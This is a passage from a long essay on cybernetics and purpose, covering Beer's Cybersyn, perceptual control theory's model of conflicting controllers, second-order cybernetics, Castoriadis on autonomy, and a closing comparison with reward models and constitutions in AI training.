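Thomas replies that Ulrich and other critics define freedom too narrowly. He takes three tests from the philosopher A. J. Ayer: whether people can get what they choose, how wide their range of choice is, and who fixes its boundaries. Allende's coalition estimated that half a million Chilean families were homeless and that half of all children under fifteen were malnourished. More output could have widened their range of choice considerably, so it's unfair to dismiss higher productivity as a merely technical aim.

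On who sets the boundaries, Thomas argues that the model is value-free and can't be blamed for how people use it. He then judges Allende's government by Karl Popper's test, whether citizens can remove their rulers without bloodshed when a majority wishes it, and finds that its leaders believed in the institutions that made this possible. This is a fair defence of Allende, but it concedes most of what Ulrich said about the model. Chile's constitution provided the protection against bad purposes, and Beer's model would work just as well without one.

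A better defence is that the model isn't neutral, because it implies that a tyranny is badly designed as well as unjust. Beer defined control as self-regulation rather than domination. He relied on the law of requisite variety, which Ashby had applied to Hitler's rule. No head office has enough responses to direct every worker, so Beer held that those in charge should intervene only as much as is needed to hold the whole together.

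The systems theorist Peter Checkland found this alarming. In a 1980 review, he wrote that the units Beer would like to call autonomous get only as much freedom as is compatible with the system's cohesion. Somebody has to decide how much that is. A minister might think the nation can't hold together if copper miners strike for higher pay, and the miners might think it can. Under Beer's rule, the minister should use no more force than cohesion requires, but the minister is also likely to be the one who decides what cohesion requires.

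Espejo defends Cybersyn for its model rather than its technology. He concedes that the operations room had many displays but few ways to communicate decisions to the outside world. But he recalls that engineers were agreeing on the performance indicators with managers and workers, and he values the model as an instrument "to balance power between the government and companies". He criticises the Uruguayan project for neglecting this and settling for a management information system, which may have made society more efficient but not necessarily more effective.

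Agreement on indicators matters, as the American definition of unemployment showed. A weaver who persuaded an engineer to record accidents as well as cloth would have changed what Corfo noticed. But she would have influenced only the indicator, and the government would still have set the plan for cloth.

Some of Beer's followers now try to build the missing politics into their organisations. In *Dis/agreement in participatory organisations*, a thesis with five case studies, Fox (2023) proposes "spaces of dissent" in groups that use cybernetic methods, and wants the whole group, rather than a few managers, to make major decisions. This answers much of Ulrich's objection by adding a principle about who should decide, which Fox draws partly from democratic theory.

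### Davies and the return of Beer

Interest in Beer grew again around the fiftieth anniversary of the coup. Munger (2023), in *The Tragedy of Stafford Beer*, recommends Beer's 1974 book *Designing Freedom* and reads it as a plan for institutions that let people use their full abilities to regulate society together. He especially admires Beer's demand that a home information system pass on nothing about its user without permission. He argues that a channel from individuals back to the system lets its owners warp what people want. The approval meters were also such a channel, although they were meant to make the government listen.

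The economist and writer Dan Davies then introduced Beer to a wider public with *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024). Davies uses the term "accountability sink" for an arrangement in which a decision is blamed on a rule or procedure, so that complaints never reach anyone who could change it. For example, an airline passenger whose flight is cancelled can shout at a gate agent who has no power to help. Davies also argues that pressure from shareholders and lenders has made many companies focus on a single financial signal and neglect the wider judgement that belongs in System Five.

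The political scientist Margaret Levi welcomed his return to cybernetics, but objected in the Niskanen Center's *When politics dams feedback* that he pays too little attention to power. She argues that better communication is necessary but can't ensure that the views of those affected inform an institution's decisions and goals. Her example is the Colorado River, whose water several American states divided in a 1922 compact. The authorities that developed around the river served powerful farmers and cities, and paid little attention to Mexico, small farmers or indigenous peoples. In Levi's account, they also resisted the best scientific and popular feedback as the harm became clearer.

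Davies's approach explains part of this failure. The negotiators of 1922 relied on records from unusually wet years, so they promised more water than the river normally carries. An institution that learned well would have corrected the mistake. Feedback can also shift the balance of power a little, because officials find it harder to ignore a dry farm once they have to record it.

But an accurate figure for the river's flow wouldn't have shown how much should go to a lettuce farm in California, a suburb in Arizona or a village in Mexico. Each could truthfully report a shortage, and relieving one might make another worse. Levi concludes that managers need criteria and methods for arbitrating between conflicting feedback, as well as the feedback.

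## What happens when many people pursue different goals for the same thing?

Levi wants managers who can arbitrate between conflicting demands, but often nobody does. People push a shared variable towards the values they each prefer. Perceptual control theory, which Powers built up from feedback loops inside one person, can also show where the variable settles.

In a passage from his 1973 book that appears in *Powers on Conflict in Control Systems* (2013), Powers defines conflict as a meeting of two control systems that try to control the same quantity at different reference values. Neither can eliminate its own error without leaving the other with one. Powers imagined two people arriving at opposite sides of a swinging door. Each pushes back when the door moves the wrong way, whereas two rocks rolling into each other would simply stop.

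### The equation for several controllers

Suppose Anna and Ben share an office that would be at 0°C if neither of them did anything. Anna wants 18 degrees and Ben wants 24. Each has a machine that can heat or cool, and each machine acts in proportion to the gap between its owner's reference value and the actual temperature, *v*. Then

Anna's action = g₁(r₁ − v)

Ben's action = g₂(r₂ − v)

v = Anna's action + Ben's action + d

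Putting the first two lines into the third and collecting the terms in *v* gives v(1 + g₁ + g₂) = g₁r₁ + g₂r₂ + d. The same steps work for any number of people. If Σ means "add up over everybody", the result is

**v = (Σ gᵢrᵢ + d) / (1 + Σ gᵢ)**

If *G* is the total gain, Σ gᵢ, and *R* is Σ gᵢrᵢ / Σ gᵢ, the equation becomes v = (G·R + d) / (1 + G), which is the equation for a single controller with gain *G* and reference value *R*. *R* is the effective reference value, an average of everyone's reference values weighted by their gains. Perceptual control theorists call it a "virtual" reference value.

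If Anna and Ben both have a gain of 10, the total gain is 20 and the effective reference value is 21. The room settles at 420/21, or 20 degrees, with Anna's machine cooling it by 20 degrees and Ben's heating it by 40. A cold spell of 4.2 degrees lowers the room to 19.8. One thermostat with a gain of 20 and a setting of 21 gave the same temperatures, but nobody in the office wants 21.

The table compares this case with three others. Positive efforts heat the room and negative ones cool it.

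| Case | Effective reference value | Room | Anna | Ben | Third agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna wants 18, Ben wants 24, gain 10 each | 21 | 20.0 | −20 | +40 | none |
| Same wishes, gain 100 each | 21 | 20.9 | −290 | +310 | none |
| Both agree on 21, gain 10 each | 21 | 20.0 | +10 | +10 | none |
| Anna and Ben as in the top row; third agent wants 30, gain 100 | 28.5 | 28.3 | −103 | −43 | +174 |

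Making Anna's and Ben's machines ten times as strong changes the temperature by less than a degree, but each machine now works against the other with a force of around 300. Powers likewise thought that in a conflict inside one person, better control systems made the results more violent and disabling.

If Anna and Ben agree on 21 degrees, the room stays at 20 and their combined effort falls from 60 to 20. A visitor who measured only the temperature couldn't tell whether they had agreed or were still in conflict. Similarly, if unemployment stayed near 6% for years, its stability would be no evidence that anyone had chosen that rate. A government might have chosen it, or the efforts of employers, unions and a central bank might have happened to balance there.

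The sociologist Kent McClelland demonstrated the effect with two controllers at a meeting of control theorists in 1993. Taylor's *Powers of Perceptual Control* explains that an observer who can only push the variable and watch it return gets the same results as from a single real controller, so the test that identified what the beavers were controlling would give the wrong answer here. Each participant notices only that the variable hardly moves, however hard he or she pushes. Only someone who can see both sides can tell that there is a conflict.

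A group may even appear to control a variable that none of its members controls. In Taylor's example, one person controls the sum x + y, while another, who sees the same object from a slightly different angle, controls 1.2x + 0.8y. An outsider who disturbed the object might conclude that somebody was controlling 1.1x + 0.9y. If x is burglary and y is vandalism, a town's police may seem to follow a policy on the balance between them that no officer or councillor has held.

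### Why influence follows gain

The bottom row of the table adds a third agent that wants 30 degrees and has a gain of 100. The figures are only an illustration, and the agent could be a person with a bigger machine, an organisation or an AI system. It supplies five-sixths of the total gain, so the temperature it wants has five-sixths of the weight in the effective reference value. Ben, who was heating the room, now has to cool it. Alone, the third agent would hold the room at 29.7 degrees, and Anna and Ben together lower that by 1.4 degrees.

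The equation has no term for whether the third agent works in the office, pays the rent or has any right to be there. A colleague who sits between Anna and Ben all day without a machine has a gain of zero, so her reference value drops out of the sum.

A person's gain depends on more than motivation. Powers and colleagues use separate constants for how strongly a person registers the variable, how much the person does about each unit of error, and how much those actions change the variable. Gain is the product of the three, so a person whose actions have no effect on the variable has zero gain, however much she cares. In a dispute over the height of new buildings, a resident may watch every planning application and write furious letters, but her gain stays low if letters have little effect on the planning committee. A developer who can pay for lawyers and surveys has a much higher gain without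 needing to care more.

Equal gains would give everyone's wishes equal weight, but the result would still differ from a majority vote. If two people want 18 degrees and a third wants 30, equal gains produce an effective reference value of 22, while a majority vote would produce 18. Which is fairer is a political question, but the people acting on the variable get the average without discussing it.

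Anna and Ben's machines also leave some error uncorrected, which determined people often won't accept. A controller with an integrator keeps adding effort for as long as any error remains. Suppose both machines have integrators, and each adds one degree's worth of heating or cooling per minute for every degree of error. The room soon reaches 21 degrees, three degrees from what Anna or Ben wants. From then on, Ben's machine adds another three degrees' worth of heating every minute and Anna's adds another three of cooling, while the temperature stays at 21.

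If Anna's machine can supply at most 100 degrees' worth of cooling, it reaches its limit after about 37 minutes. If Ben's machine is bigger, it then brings the room to 24 degrees. McClelland's controllers had integrators, and according to Taylor their conflict would escalate until one reached its maximum output, after which the other would control the variable as if the first weren't there. Gain therefore determines the value only until one side reaches its limit. After that, the outcome depends on which side reached its limit first, so a long period of stability may end in a sudden change.

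The winner's control may not last. The psychologist Richard Marken called winning a conflict "a fool's paradise" in an email discussion that Bourbon, Cziko and colleagues (1992) published as *Social Control*. He wrote that "the loser never really goes away" and that the winner comes to imagine that force will always work.

### Is the variable under control?

Kent McClelland regards people keeping something stable together as collective control, even when they disagree about what its value should be. According to his Grinnell College faculty profile, his recent research concerns how social and cultural structures emerged from such control. His 2004 paper on the subject is subtitled "Constructing Order from Conflict".

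There is a good case for taking this order seriously. In a passage Taylor quotes, McClelland describes work as creating and maintaining stable things that other people can use. Builders, janitors and shop assistants all keep some part of the shared environment predictable, and without continual work it would begin to crumble. People can plan around a stable room or price whether or not anyone chose its value. Nobody chose most of the English language, and its speakers would be worse off if they had to agree on each word before using it.

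Marken is more suspicious, and warns in his chapter *Social Control* (2021) that a variable in a conflict "can appear to be under control when it isn't". He wants researchers to distinguish such virtual controlled variables from ones that a collective really controls, as when several people work together to produce a result that none could produce alone.

Under the equation, McClelland's and Marken's descriptions predict the same temperatures, so measuring the temperature can't show which one fits a case, but other observations could. Suppose an experimenter brings the room to exactly 21 degrees. If Anna and Ben have agreed on 21, both machines stop. If they are in conflict, Anna's cools by 30 while Ben's heats by 30. Or suppose Anna goes home. If they had agreed, Ben's machine alone holds the room at about 19 degrees, a little cooler than before because the total gain has fallen. If they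 were in conflict, the room warms to nearly 22 because Anna's machine is no longer cooling it.

McClelland is right that the office resists cold spells, which is the part of control that regulation covers. But Marken's distinction is more useful for deciding who set the reference value. It prevents an observer from crediting Anna and Ben with a joint decision they never made, and from telling Anna she must be content with 20 degrees because the office has "chosen" it.

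Both accounts apply only where people act on a variable because they want it at some value. Taylor distinguishes this from the side effects of controlling other things, using climate change as an example. Drivers, farmers and steelmakers control where they are, what they grow and what they sell, and presumably none of them is trying to make the Earth warmer. In the equation, their emissions are part of the disturbance, *d*. If nobody acts on the temperature for its own sake, the total gain is zero and the equation becomes v = d, so the disturbance alone determines the temperature and there is no effective reference value.

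### Marken's tracking experiment

Conflict can also make competent controllers look incompetent. Marken (1992), in *Conflict and Control*, compared a person at a computer with a simulation of two independent control systems. The person moved a mouse to keep a cursor on a target at position 250 across the screen and 150 on the vertical scale, while changing disturbances pushed the cursor about. If *m* and *n* are the horizontal and vertical positions of the mouse, the cursor obeyed two equations:

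horizontal position = a·m + b·n + disturbance

vertical position = c·m + e·n + disturbance

Marken could choose the four constants. Their determinant, a·e − b·c, measures how far the two goals are from conflict. If it is zero, the two equations generally have no joint solution, and correcting one error disturbs the other. Otherwise, some position of the mouse satisfies both.

An invented example shows why a small determinant causes trouble. Suppose disturbances push the cursor 10 units too far in one direction and 10 units short in the other. If *a* and *e* are 1 and *b* and *c* are 0, the determinant is 1, and moving the mouse 10 units each way cancels the disturbances. If *b* and *c* are 0.9 instead, the determinant is 0.19, and the mouse has to move 100 units each way.

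The person's average error rose steadily as the determinant fell, although Marken had expected the determinant not to matter as long as a solution existed. The simulated controllers moved the mouse almost exactly as the person did, and their control also got worse. Once Marken removed the disturbances, both the person and the model reached the target even when the goals were close to conflict.

He reported the pattern but not the size of the errors. Both goals belonged to one person, so the experiment can't show how two people would behave, but it does support the model of conflict as two ordinary feedback loops that interfere with each other. Marken pointed out that the simulated controllers had the same high gain throughout. They controlled the cursor almost perfectly when the determinant was large and badly when it was small, so an observer who saw only the bad performance might have blamed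 weak controllers.

Public bodies can run into the same problem. A reservoir's managers may have to keep it full in case of drought and leave room for floodwater. In ordinary years one water level may satisfy both demands, much as Marken's cursor reached its target when nothing disturbed it. In a year of extreme weather the managers fail at one task or the other, and the public may conclude that they are incompetent. Marken suggested training for a person whose control systems are poor, and "going up a level", to the goals behind the conflicting ones, for a person whose goals conflict. A town has no such higher level unless its people set one up.

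### Powers on society as a control system

Powers resisted treating the effective reference value as the society's own goal. In *Living Control Systems II*, he writes that control theory is "above all a theory of individual organization" and that social laws emerge from the characteristics of individuals. In the 1992 discussion that Bourbon and colleagues published, he added that no higher system regulates the relations between organisms, and that at that level there is no control, "only limits". He thought that positive feedback, in which a change causes more change in the same direction, might be important between organisms, although negative feedback dominated inside each one.

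A computer demonstration described by IAPCT, an association for perceptual control theory, shows how order can emerge without a higher system. Each simulated person has two control loops, one for getting close to a target and one for keeping a certain distance from everyone else. No loop in the program has the crowd's shape as its controlled variable. Changing the settings produces patterns ranging from ducklings following a parent to the movement of a large crowd.

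Powers also doubted that society controls what people think. To do so, it would have to restore a person's old opinion whenever he changed his mind, and it can't know what he thinks. Censors and schoolteachers sometimes try to control opinions, but they do so as individuals with their own reference values.

Powers's denial that control systems exist above the level of the person is convincing for a whole society but less so for institutions. A central bank with an inflation target works as a feedback loop, and continues to do so after its governor retires. Powers could correctly answer that only the bank's members perceive an error and act on it. But the target they act on may predate them all, and it is a better guide to future interest rates than their private wishes. A society can therefore contain control systems larger than a person without being one itself.

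People who agree on a target's name may still have different reference values for it. In a later discussion, published as *Conflict, Belief, Standards* (Ford, Forssell and colleagues, 1993), Powers used "helping the poor" as his example. Democrats, he said, meant giving poor people money and services, while Republicans meant enabling them to manage without such gifts. Even people who perceived the standard in the same way could disagree about how much help was enough, and for whom. He concluded that the history of standards in human societies is "a story of conflict, not sharing".

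Powers complained in 1983 that proposals for redesigning society described at length how the system should work but covered little about the people who would have to live under it. He thought planners tended to fall back on force when those people wanted something else. The Twin Oaks community in Virginia avoided that outcome. Its members founded it in 1967 on the principles of *Walden Two*, the psychologist B. F. Skinner's novel about a society that planners run by rewarding good behaviour. Tom Bourbon, a psychologist who corresponded with a resident in the 1980s, learned that members had kept the community going but dropped many of Skinner's principles within two or three years, because they found that his design stood in the way of the free community they wanted.

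## How does second-order cybernetics answer?

The members of Twin Oaks revised their community's purposes from the inside, and early cybernetics did not account well for people who do that. Ashby took the goal as settled before the regulator starts work, and Rosenblueth and colleagues inferred it from a torpedo's behaviour. In both accounts, the person who names the goal is outside the system. From the late 1960s, some cyberneticians developed second-order cybernetics, which treats the observer, with his or her own purposes, as part of the system studied.

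Glanville's *The purpose of second-order cybernetics* dates the field to 1968, when the anthropologist Margaret Mead addressed the founding meeting of the American Society for Cybernetics and urged its members to organise their society on the principles they taught. Her title, "The Cybernetics of Cybernetics", came from Heinz von Foerster, a physicist from Vienna who ran the Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois, where Ashby also worked.

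In second-order cybernetics, the householder describes the system herself, and she has to state and answer for the temperature she wants. The name makes this easy to confuse with the second loops of Ashby and Powers. An engineer can describe the householder's loop from outside, as he does the heating system's, and the temperature she wants is then only a number in his equation.

### From observed systems to observing systems

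The British cybernetician Gordon Pask set out to extend the meaning of "goal" in a 1969 paper on cybernetics in the behavioural sciences. He distinguished taciturn systems, which can't talk, from systems that use language. To find the goal of a taciturn system such as a thermostat, an observer must watch it and assert what it is for. A person can tell the observer her goal, or adopt or refuse one that he suggests. She may be lying or mistaken, but an observer who only watches her, as he would a thermostat, ignores much of the evidence.

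In a 1979 address, which appears in his *Understanding Understanding* (2003), von Foerster called first-order cybernetics the cybernetics of observed systems and second-order cybernetics the cybernetics of observing systems. He also took up Pask's related distinction between first-order stipulations, in which the observer states the system's purpose, and second-order stipulations, in which the observer states his own.

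Suppose a county hires a consultant to study a village school with 30 pupils. She reports that the school exists to teach children at a reasonable cost, and that a larger school six miles away does so for half the money. Her statement of the school's purpose is a first-order stipulation. Her figures may be right, but they don't establish that purpose. In a second-order stipulation, she would write that the county is paying her to find savings and that she considers small schools a luxury. A father who wants his daughter to be able to walk to school could then argue with her about what each of them wants.

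Von Foerster thought the rule that an observer's properties must stay out of his descriptions was nonsense, because an observer without properties couldn't describe anything. He gave the example of American judges who try to list the properties that make something obscene. If Mr X calls a painting obscene, we learn a lot about Mr X and very little about the painting. But people with different politics can read the same figure off a thermometer, and science depends on that agreement. The criticism works best for words such as "obscene", "failing" and "expensive", which compare a thing with somebody's reference value.

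Von Foerster concluded that a cybernetics of society has to be second-order. His argument is brief, and its steps are roughly these:

1. Anyone who studies a society takes part in it, so a social cybernetician is inside the system she describes.
2. A participant can state a purpose of her own. Von Foerster calls such a person autonomous.
3. If participants don't state their own purposes, somebody else will determine purposes for them.
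4. People who work to somebody else's purposes can disown what they do by saying that they only obeyed orders.
5. A cybernetics of society must therefore let each participant state his or her own purpose.

The third step overlooks that people who keep quiet about their purposes may end up with a goal that nobody chose. Nobody determined the temperature in Anna and Ben's office, which settled at a value neither of them wanted. The risk of such an outcome gives people another reason to state their purposes, since Anna and Ben would at least discover that they were in conflict.

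The "must" in the last step is moral. A government that treats its citizens as parts of a mechanism may still predict the birth rate well, so von Foerster hasn't shown that first-order social science fails as science. He objects that it gives people an excuse to treat a purpose somebody chose as a fact about the system.

### Is a purpose in the system or in the description?

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela call living things "purposeless systems" in *Autopoiesis and Cognition*. They describe a living system as autopoietic, or self-producing, because it is a network of processes that makes the components which keep the network going. They argue that an observer attributes purpose to such a system by relating its changes to a wider context. For example, a biologist who says that the heart is for pumping blood has looked at the heart and the whole animal together,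 while the heart's cells respond only to conditions around them. On this view, purpose helps people talk about an animal but doesn't explain how the animal works.

Maturana and Varela still think that organisms have reference values. They write that an organism holds certain variables steady and, in the same process, specifies the values around which it holds them. A marmot's body stays near 37°C in summer and cools to a few degrees above freezing in hibernation, without anyone resetting it. Maturana and Varela distinguish the value a variable stays near from the purpose for which somebody wants it there, which were easy to confuse in the heated room. They explain the value by self-production and assign the purpose to the observer.

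This explains where a marmot's reference values come from without invoking an outside controller. It is much less helpful for a village school, which doesn't produce its own bricks and teachers, and whose users can give reasons for wanting it open or closed.

Varela later changed his mind about purpose. In *Life after Kant*, Weber and Varela (2002) proposed a basic revision of how biologists understand teleology, with Jonas as a central figure. They treat purpose in living things as a real biological feature, bound up with how an organism establishes its own identity, whereas it had come to look like something the observer adds. *Living systems* disputes this later use of teleological concepts by comparing it with the original account of autopoiesis. The dispute matters less for people than for bacteria, because both sides can accept that people adopt purposes and tell one another about them.

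Glanville argues that purpose depends on where the observer stands. Someone on a cliff can see a ship and a port separately, notice that the ship keeps turning towards the port, and conclude that it is heading there. In Glanville's account, the observer makes the connection between the two, and can do so only because he is separate from both. An observer inside the system lacks that separation, so he can't determine whether the system has a goal. Glanville allows that it may have one, but holds that we can never know.

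Glanville's argument concerns discovering a purpose by observation, and it doesn't prevent anyone from adopting one. A captain who decides to sail for Lisbon doesn't need to infer her destination from the ship's movements, because she chose it. The argument therefore conflicts with von Foerster, who wants people inside a system to state their purposes, only if it is taken literally.

His revision of control is less convincing. He points out that a thermostat's switch turns the boiler on and off, but the boiler's heat also turns the switch on and off. He concludes that each controls the other and that control lies between them. He is right that the regulation is circular, but setting the target is not. Turning the dial changes the room's temperature, while a stronger boiler doesn't move the dial.

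Second-order cybernetics answers Jonas's charge that cyberneticians exempt themselves from their own theory. Von Foerster observed that it takes a brain to write a theory of the brain, so a complete theory has to account for how it was written, and its writer has to account for herself. Maturana and Varela also include themselves among the organisms that appear to specify a purpose in advance. A cybernetician who follows von Foerster has to say what she wants from her research, but saying so doesn't explain how she came to want it.

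### Questions that proof can't settle

In a lecture to family therapists, *Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics* (von Foerster, 1991), von Foerster explained why people must answer for their purposes. He said that some questions are decidable. The framework in which they are asked and its rules already fix the answer, and people only have to find it. Anyone can quickly determine whether 3,396,714 is divisible by 2, but other decidable questions take centuries. Fermat's last theorem was still unproved when he spoke, but its answer already followed from the rules of arithmetic, and Andrew Wiles proved it a few years later.

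He then stated what he called his metaphysical postulate, that "we can decide" only the questions that are undecidable in principle. Where no rule compels an answer, people are free to choose one, and are therefore responsible for it. He thought many people find this responsibility unbearable and try to avoid it. They build hierarchies in which nobody can locate who is responsible, or they say, like Pontius Pilate, that they had no choice. He saw objectivity as another way to avoid responsibility, because someone who only reports the facts seems to have decided nothing.

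The postulate helps separate two questions about American interest rates in the early 1980s. Whether higher rates would bring down inflation was a question for evidence, but evidence alone could not answer whether lower inflation was worth unemployment of 9.6%. A central banker who said that the economy left him no choice would have been presenting his answer to the second question as an answer to the first.

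Von Foerster's postulate depends only on the narrow claim that some questions about what to do remain open even after all the evidence has been collected. His own examples are less careful. He calls the origin of the universe undecidable because nobody was there to watch it, but geologists have learned a good deal about how the dinosaurs died out, which nobody watched either. He also says that nobody can know whether a murderer was insane, though psychiatrists can at least rule out some answers.

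He also distinguished morality from ethics. Moral codes begin with people who see themselves as independent observers and tell others "thou shalt", while ethics begins with people who see themselves as participants and can only tell themselves "I shall". On this view, the consultant and the father would each have to decide for themselves what to do.

### Does stating a purpose explain or justify it?

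Suppose the father says he wants his daughter to walk to school. We can ask why, and he may mention his own childhood or his dislike of cars. Each answer raises another question, as in a hierarchy of loops. Saying "I shall" doesn't end the questions or make the purpose a good one. A landowner might honestly say that he wants the school closed so that he can buy the building cheaply.

Von Foerster has a good reply about explanation. In an interview that follows the lecture in *Understanding Understanding*, he separates explanations that use "because of" from those that use "in order to". A physicist says the light came on because a girl turned the switch, while a cybernetician says she turned it in order to have a lit room. Both can be true, and neither has to explain what the other explains. A psychologist may study the father's history, but a council doesn't need it to know what he is asking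 for.

Second-order cyberneticians reply that people can't test whether a purpose is justified until somebody states it. While the consultant's dislike of small schools stayed hidden in the phrase "reasonable cost", the villagers could dispute only her arithmetic. Once she admits the dislike, they can ask her to defend it. But they also need a standard for judging her defence, and von Foerster offers the rule that one should always act so as to "increase the number of choices".

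This rules out some conduct, such as a general cancelling elections or an official concealing a cheaper plan, because both leave people with fewer choices. It doesn't settle whether to close the school, because keeping it open gives parents two schools to choose from, while closing it might pay for an evening bus that lets teenagers choose where to spend their time. Counting the choices isn't enough, so somebody has to judge which ones matter and whose. Von Foerster shows how people can take responsibility for a purpose, but doing so doesn't make the purpose good.

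### Can autonomous people have a common goal?

If forty villagers each state a purpose, the village still has to make one decision about its only school. Likewise, Anna and Ben could sincerely state the temperatures they want without changing the temperature of the office. Von Foerster makes the problem harder by limiting ethics to "I shall". A decision to close a school binds the people who opposed it, so it contains a "thou shalt" however the county words it.

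Von Foerster's answer is dialogue. Descartes wrote "I think, therefore I am", but he published it for other people to read, so von Foerster thought he should in fairness have written "I think, therefore we are". In Pask's more detailed theory of conversation, as Glanville summarises it, each person builds an understanding of what the other has offered, rather than receiving the other's meaning directly, and gives it back in a new form. The other compares this with what he meant and tries again if it doesn't match. This is a feedback loop in which the error is a misunderstanding and neither person can correct it alone.

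Such a conversation can change what people want as well as what they know. The consultant might learn that the father's objection is to the main road, and the father might learn that the county would run a minibus. Their underlying purposes were compatible, although their original ones weren't. The machines in Anna and Ben's office can't change their reference values this way, since each keeps the setting its owner gave it.

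But people can understand one another perfectly and still disagree. A widow who wants the school because it keeps young families in the village will not get what she wants from a minibus, and explaining this more clearly won't make the money go further. The villagers then need a decision procedure that the losers will accept. Von Foerster comes close to this problem in a story about a friend who grew up in Marrakesh, on the street between the Jewish and Arab quarters. The friend told him that both sides were right, and that the problem was trust, not truth. Trust may well lead people to accept a vote they have lost, but it doesn't settle who should vote or whether a majority is enough.

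### What if the system has shaped the observer?

The father probably learned at school what a good school is, and the consultant learned to calculate costs per pupil from her profession. When either says "I want", they may only be repeating a reference value that the system supplied. Easton's theory had the same problem when authorities helped create the demands they later satisfied. *Measuring the Machine* describes a third-order cybernetics that also studies the norms and power structures that shape observers. This work is worthwhile, but whoever does it will have grown up with norms too, so adding another order can't produce an observer free of influence.

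Nobody needs such a point to be autonomous. People learn their language from others and then use it to say things nobody taught them, including criticism of those they learned it from. They can also examine one of their standards by using the others, and examine those later. The members of Twin Oaks did this when they judged Skinner's principles by their own wish for a free community.

The reply shows that people whom a system has shaped can still revise its goals, but it gives no sure test of whether they have done so in a particular case. An observer can look for signs, such as whether people know of alternatives, whether they can object without punishment, and whether anything has ever changed because they objected. These are mostly facts about institutions, which von Foerster's ethics of individual responsibility hardly covers.

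### Castoriadis and societies that know they make their laws

The Greek-French philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis tried to supply what was missing. He broke with the Trotskyism of his youth partly because he thought socialism had to mean self-government, in factories as well as in politics, rather than central planning by a bureaucracy. He used "autonomy" in its Greek sense of giving oneself a law. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cornelius Castoriadis (1922—1997)* describes this as people setting their own limits or laws through lucid deliberation.

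Castoriadis held that every society makes its own laws, but that most societies hide this from themselves and credit the laws to gods, ancestors or nature. He called this heteronomy, rule by another. *Confronting Heteronomy* concludes that people who confront such a law are confronting themselves, since they created the "other" that seems to impose it. The Spartan poet Tyrtaeus, for example, credited his city's constitution to Apollo's oracle at Delphi, while Athenian decrees opened by stating that the council and the people had decided. Men made the rules in both cities, but only the Athenian wording made this explicit, and people who know they made a rule also know they could make a different one.

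Von Foerster's ethics asked each person to own his or her purposes. Castoriadis went further and asked people to own their common rules, which somebody has to be able to enforce. His account also covers cases that an analysis of influence would miss, such as a society that has no foreign ruler or secret manipulator but still follows reference values its members take for facts of nature.

Castoriadis and Varela were both interested in systems that produce themselves, but they defined autonomy differently. Castoriadis reviewed Varela's *Principles of Biological Autonomy* in 1980, and the two men discussed the subject on French radio in 1995. Varela called living things autonomous because they are closed, meaning that their own processes specify what they maintain. For Castoriadis, autonomy in a society begins when people break through its closure and ask whether its rules are right. A city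 that preserved its inherited customs as faithfully as a cell preserves its organisation would be autonomous by Varela's biological standard and heteronomous by Castoriadis's. The autonomy of cells therefore can't simply be scaled up to societies, because it explains how a society keeps its ways but leaves out how people choose them.

Castoriadis also had a deeper disagreement with theorists of autopoiesis. *Towards a Post-Phenomenology of Life* (Adams, 2008) explains that Castoriadis distinguished producing a difference from creating something truly other. A form that is only different follows from what came before, as a new chess position follows from the rules and the last move. A truly other form doesn't, and he called its creation *ex nihilo*, from nothing. He thought most theorists of autopoiesis could describe only the production of difference. In his view, when a society creates a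 new institution, no earlier state determines it.

If Castoriadis was right, Ashby's general argument fails for societies. Ashby reasoned that any system either follows a fixed rule or is changed from outside, but Castoriadis denied that history follows a rule at all. It is hard to see what evidence could establish his claim, because when historians cannot find the causes of an institution, there may have been none or the records may be poor. The philosopher Paul Ricoeur defended a more modest view in a dialogue with Castoriadis. According to Public Seminar's *imagination and interpretation* (2018), Ricoeur thought that a society inherits a world that is not fixed and reinterprets it.

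Ricoeur's view is enough for political purposes. The Athenians may have inherited every idea they used, and an observer who knew enough might even have predicted their decrees. They could still know that the decrees were theirs, argue about them and repeal them. Collective autonomy in this sense depends on what people know and can do, and doesn't require their decisions to come from nothing.

A harder problem is the person who loses the vote. If the villagers decide to close the school, it sounds odd to say that the widow, who opposed closing it, gave herself that decision. Castoriadis answered that a law can be mine if I had a real opportunity to take part in making it, even if my preference lost. That standard is reasonable, and it answers the question Beer's model left open by including the people who live under a rule among those who decide it. But it comes from a commitment to democracy,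 not from cybernetics, and the theory of feedback gives someone who thinks experts should decide no reason to change his mind.

Much of what Castoriadis admired also fails this standard, because women, slaves and resident foreigners had no vote in Athens. People who know that they make their own laws can also make terrible ones. Plutarch reports that the politician Alcibiades supported the decree under which the Athenians killed the men of Melos. The Athenians were responsible for that decision because they made it themselves rather than taking it from an oracle, but their autonomy did not make it a better decision.

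### The same distinction in AI training

Recent writers have applied these ideas to how companies train AI models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns from their judgements, and training moves the first model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) also describes a variant in which another AI system supplies some or all of the judgements, based on a "constitution" of rules that people have written.

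*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) traces such methods to Wiener's control theory because they reduce the deviation of a system's output from a reference signal. Here the signal is a finite and fairly static set of human preferences, which people have to supply before the model can learn from it. *Measuring the Machine* uses a thermostat to separate three questions: whether the room has reached the set temperature, why the dial has that setting, and who defines comfort. For AI, the corresponding questions are whether training achieves its objective, who judged the answers and under what instructions, and whose moral assumptions and institutional incentives lie behind the objective.

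*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* uses the term differently and calls human feedback "second-order regulation", since the reward model governs the model that gives the answers. That makes it a higher loop, like the householder's hand on the dial, but not second-order in von Foerster's sense, because nobody can hold a reward model responsible for its scores. The people who judge the answers do have purposes, but a simple preference between two answers doesn't record them. One person may choose an answer because it is true and another because it is polite, and the data will be the same. A written constitution is closer to what von Foerster wanted, provided its writers present it as their own choice, because other people can then read the purpose and dispute it.

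## What if AI changes the goals by which people judge it?

People who dispute an AI company's constitution have to judge it by their own standards, and using AI may change those standards. If the standards move towards what AI systems already do, people will find less to object to, and the measured error will shrink just as it would if the systems had improved.

### How a goal drifts

Researchers in system dynamics, the study of how feedback and delays make things change over time, call this pattern eroding or drifting goals. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows (1991) called it "drift to low performance" in a newspaper column about proposed national standards for closing polluted American beaches. The standards would have made the warnings consistent without making the water cleaner. Her own jogging goal had drifted in the same way, from six miles to four, then to two, and to none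 by the time she wrote the column.

The Systems Thinker's *Introducing the Systems Archetypes* describes a food company whose managers, busy cutting costs, let the quality standard for a snack slip for over ten years, until customers noticed. Lowering a goal is tempting because it immediately closes the gap between goal and performance, while corrective action usually takes time, as The Systems Thinker explains elsewhere.

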